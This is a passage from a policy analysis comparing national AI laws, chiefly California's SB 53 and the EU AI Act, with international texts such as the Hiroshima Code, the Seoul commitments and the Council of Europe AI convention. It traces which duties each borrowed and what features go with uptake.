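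Some cases barely pass the test in the last column. The Seoul commitments, for instance, still exist, but companies have loosened many of the frameworks they wrote under them.

### One model released in two markets

Suppose an American developer with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a closed model using 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer has signed the EU Code and plans to launch the model in California and the EU on 1 March 2027. The next table shows its main duties under SB 53, the AI Act and the Code.

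A link between a national rule and an international text counts as documented if officials have said they used the text. It counts as likely if the rule and the text share distinctive wording, if the drafters said they considered international approaches and the duty closely matches one, or if legislators relied on a company practice that the text had helped to spread. It counts as absent if there is only a general resemblance.

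| Stage | California | EU | Closest international text | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether the law applies | The model fits the state's definition and exceeds 10^26 operations | The model exceeds 10^25 operations, so the developer notifies the Commission; the product built on it is an AI system | OECD definition; nothing for the compute thresholds | EU documented, California likely; thresholds absent |
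| Safety framework | Publishes it and must follow it | Adopts it by 15 February and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy | Seoul commitments | Likely in both; indirect in California |
| Testing | Assesses catastrophic risks as its own framework describes | Evaluates four named risks, usually with outsiders | Hiroshima Code, Action 1 | EU likely, California absent |
| Security | Describes how it protects unreleased weights | Protects them | Hiroshima Code, Action 6; Seoul commitments | EU likely, California absent |
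| Decision to launch | No limit except its own framework | Launches only if it can justify the risks as acceptable | Seoul commitments | EU likely; no duty in California |
| Training data | Nothing in SB 53 | Adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of the training content | Hiroshima Code, Action 11 | Absent |
| Launch | Publishes a transparency report by 1 March | Sends the AI Office a full report by 1 March, or by 22 March if it qualifies for extra time | Hiroshima Code, Action 3 | Absent in both |
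| Serious incident | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger | Makes a first report within two to 15 days | Hiroshima Code, Action 4, without deadlines | Absent in both |
| Later changes | Publishes a changed framework and its reasons within 30 days | Updates its model report at least every six months, unless little has changed | Seoul commitments: explain changes | Absent in both |

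The one documented link, the OECD's definition, has little to do with release. The developer would have to run the same tests even if the definition were removed.

In the EU, the likely links cover the steps that matter most before a launch: the framework, the tests, the security of the weights and the decision itself. In California, they cover only a definition and the framework. Some links now counted as absent could become likely if drafting records became available. The link to California's security duty counts as absent because the White House pledges already contained the duty's distinctive wording.

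The White House might also ask to examine the model before the developer's trusted partners receive it. That review is voluntary, so it isn't in the table, but it could affect the launch date more than anything listed there.

### Comparing many laws at once

Seven cases are too few to show how common these patterns are. Digital Policy Alert, an independent repository of digital rules, has much broader coverage. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Taha, 2026) reports that the repository monitors over 60 jurisdictions and links each entry to an official government source, so others can check its work.

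Governments stress different OECD principles. *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), which coded 11 rulebooks by type of requirement, also found that governments imposing the same requirement disagree on its details.

In the example above, if the developer discovers on 12 April that its model has caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, it owes the EU a first report by 14 April. If the event is also a critical safety incident under California's law, the ordinary deadline there is 27 April. Someone coding the two laws would put both duties under incident reporting, and a chart would show the EU and California as agreeing, although the developer's lawyers would need a separate procedure for each.

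On a larger scale, a Digital Policy Alert report from November 2026 compares 84 AI laws and regulations in 19 jurisdictions with nine international frameworks. A sample of that size guards against conclusions that rest on a few famous statutes, but it doesn't show who borrowed from whom. If a law and a framework both call for risk assessment, the legislators may have copied the framework, written it themselves in another meeting, or never read it.

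Categories built from the OECD principles make this worse, because almost any AI law fits them. A comparison made at one moment can also mislead. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among officials and experts in which one speaker distinguished real divergence from differences that appear when governments move in the same direction at different speeds. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to code the same countries again a few years later.

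Counting laws is a worse measure because it gives the EU AI Act the same weight as a short amendment about deepfakes. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) uses the repository's data for the G20 countries and warns that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones.

### Other explanations for a match

Stray page numbers in Japan's AI guidelines and the outdated definition in the American act of 2020 reveal the sources of those texts. Scholars trace copies of old manuscripts in the same way, by looking for shared mistakes, because two scribes rarely make the same odd mistake independently.

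Software can do part of this work. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026), a civil rights group, has used text comparison to find American AI bills that reuse language from two model bills, the Workday Model Bill and one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Researchers could run the same search on national laws and international texts. They would also need dates to tell which document came first, and they could miss some influence because legislative drafters often rewrite what they borrow.

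Even proven copying may be weaker evidence of influence than it seems if the same people wrote both texts, as with the OECD's definition and the AI Act. If American regulators later adopt the Network's guidance, they will mostly be adopting an American draft. The most convincing evidence would come from a government that took no part in drafting a text, had no earlier policy of the same kind, and then used the text's distinctive wording. None of the seven cases is a clear example of this on release rules.

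Incidents can also push governments towards similar rules at about the same time. In March 2026, AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries* (2026) described Australia's approach through its National AI Plan, which combined economic goals with a promise to keep Australians safe. Australia introduced the compulsory duties only after the intrusion into the Medicare portal, although the Seoul commitments had been available to copy for more than two years. It helps to consider the timing of a government's rules separately from the source of their wording.

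Rules in large markets can also influence practice elsewhere. New York's act follows California's, and the ACLU notes that scholars expect this "California effect" to spread through other states. Europe can have a similar effect even if no foreign legislature acts, because a developer that has built its procedures for the AI Office may use them everywhere. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise worried that European standards could become the global norm through a process that outsiders find hard to influence.

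Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the United States is arriving at the same protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). She has an obvious interest in presenting the EU's approach as inevitable. But if she is right, the EU and the United States could end up with similar rules without either copying the other, and a researcher who later noticed the similarity might wrongly credit an international code.

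### A treaty as a contrast

All the international texts in the seven cases are voluntary. Comparing them with the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty, gives some idea of whether legal force makes a policy last longer.

The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16, on risk management, comes close to a release rule. Under it, governments must require testing before an AI system's first use, but only "where appropriate". The article does not define what result counts as a pass, and it has no provisions specific to frontier models. Each government must also assess for itself whether certain uses need a ban or a moratorium.

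The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government chooses its approach. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply them through its AI Act, so the convention adds no obvious new duty for a developer that already obeys the Act.

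The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and had 21 signatories by June 2026, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It enters into force just over three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five are from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified in May 2026, and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, as the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records. The lists showed no other ratifications up to 9 November.

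The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least two of the three missing ratifications must come from member states. If the fifth ratification arrived on 15 January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May, almost three years after its adoption. By contrast, Japan copied the Hiroshima Code into its guidelines in six months.

So far, the treaty's clearest effect has been to repeat European law at the international level. Eunews reported that when the EU signed, Ursula von der Leyen celebrated that the AI Act "goes global". The European Parliament later gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the convention as placing existing EU policies in an international framework. Bosnia and Herzegovina will be a more interesting test of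 the treaty's effect, because it is outside the EU and can't simply point to the AI Act to show that it complies.

Binding laws are not especially stable either. Colorado passed an AI law for the private sector that required "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination (Faveri et al.), then later limited its rules (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (White & Case).

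Binding rules still have some advantages. The EU had to pass an amendment in public to change the AI Act, whereas xAI revised its voluntary framework four times without explaining why. A new government would also have to give formal notice before leaving a treaty in force. But governments know this when they negotiate, so they ask for softer duties and take longer to ratify. The American signature from 2024 has outlasted a change of president, but the new president has very few obligations under it because the United States has not ratified the treaty.

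### Which features go with uptake

Domestic legal authority seems to matter more than any other factor in the table. The EU Code took effect because a law already provided for it and the AI Office could act on it. The White House could put its review into practice within weeks because it already had influence over the companies. The Network's members are mostly research bodies, and after two years of cooperation, no regulator is required to use their joint work.

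Uptake is also more common when legislators can copy the wording with little adaptation, and when large companies already follow the practice, which makes it easier to require. Deadlines also help, as they did with the Seoul frameworks.

Faveri and colleagues looked for lessons in nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the web. They recommend settling definitions and measurements early and building trust through verification. The OECD's record fits the advice on definitions. The advice on verification is harder to judge, because compliance has been verified for hardly any of the voluntary AI texts.

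Wide support for a process doesn't seem to predict much about whether countries will adopt its text. Dozens of governments back the Hiroshima Process, yet the only documented copying of the Code is in Japan.

Countries that lead international work on AI do not reliably pass laws at home either. The United Kingdom hosted the first AI summit and coordinates the Network. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026, while Prime Minister Andy Burnham was promising a "new global code" for AI, his AI minister refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Singapore led much of the Network's joint testing, and Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026) lists it among four jurisdictions with only voluntary schemes.

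Tanner and colleagues describe how Singapore matches companies with outside testers, and how demand was strong enough that it added an accreditation programme for the testers. Developers still decide whether to submit a frontier model, but the scheme may change more products than a weak statute would. Singapore's government might therefore object that legislation is the wrong measure.

The openly drafted EU Code and the closed White House framework both became working policy, so a rule evidently doesn't need broad participation to take effect in the jurisdiction that writes it. This is the most uncomfortable result for supporters of multi-stakeholder processes. Openness may matter more abroad, because foreign regulators can borrow from the EU Code but not from a secret framework.

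Tanner and colleagues report on a related way of thinking about which texts last, which calls some texts "anchors" on which later ones build. Participants considered the OECD principles and definition among the closest to a universal anchor, and warned that naming too many anchors would make the label useless. They also saw a risk that harmonisation could settle on the least that everyone would accept. Something similar happened when the US states took up the Seoul frameworks without the promise not to deploy.

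None of the seven cases has a permanent central body with power over AI developers, so whether one would do better is an open question. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, prefers to build up separate institutions, linked by common standards, that can test models and challenge both governments and companies. He warns that governments otherwise depend on the companies they regulate for the evidence that regulation requires. The national institutes are a partial version of this. The White House's September request about British testers suggests that, under either design, expert testers without a right of access are in a weak position.

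All these patterns rest on very few cases. The features discussed here include legal authority, copyable wording, existing practice, deadlines, broad support and open participation. If each of these six is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and the cases can cover at most seven. The EU Code had legal authority, a deadline and open participation, so we can't tell which of them caused its success.

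The cases aren't independent, since several drew on one another or on the White House pledges. They are also well known, so the comparison leaves out codes that governments agreed to and then forgot. Some of those may also have had firm deadlines and wording that others could copy.

Australia's bill, expected in early 2027, should add useful evidence because its drafters can choose between American, European and international wording for the same duties. Any wording they copy, including mistakes, will show which texts they worked from.
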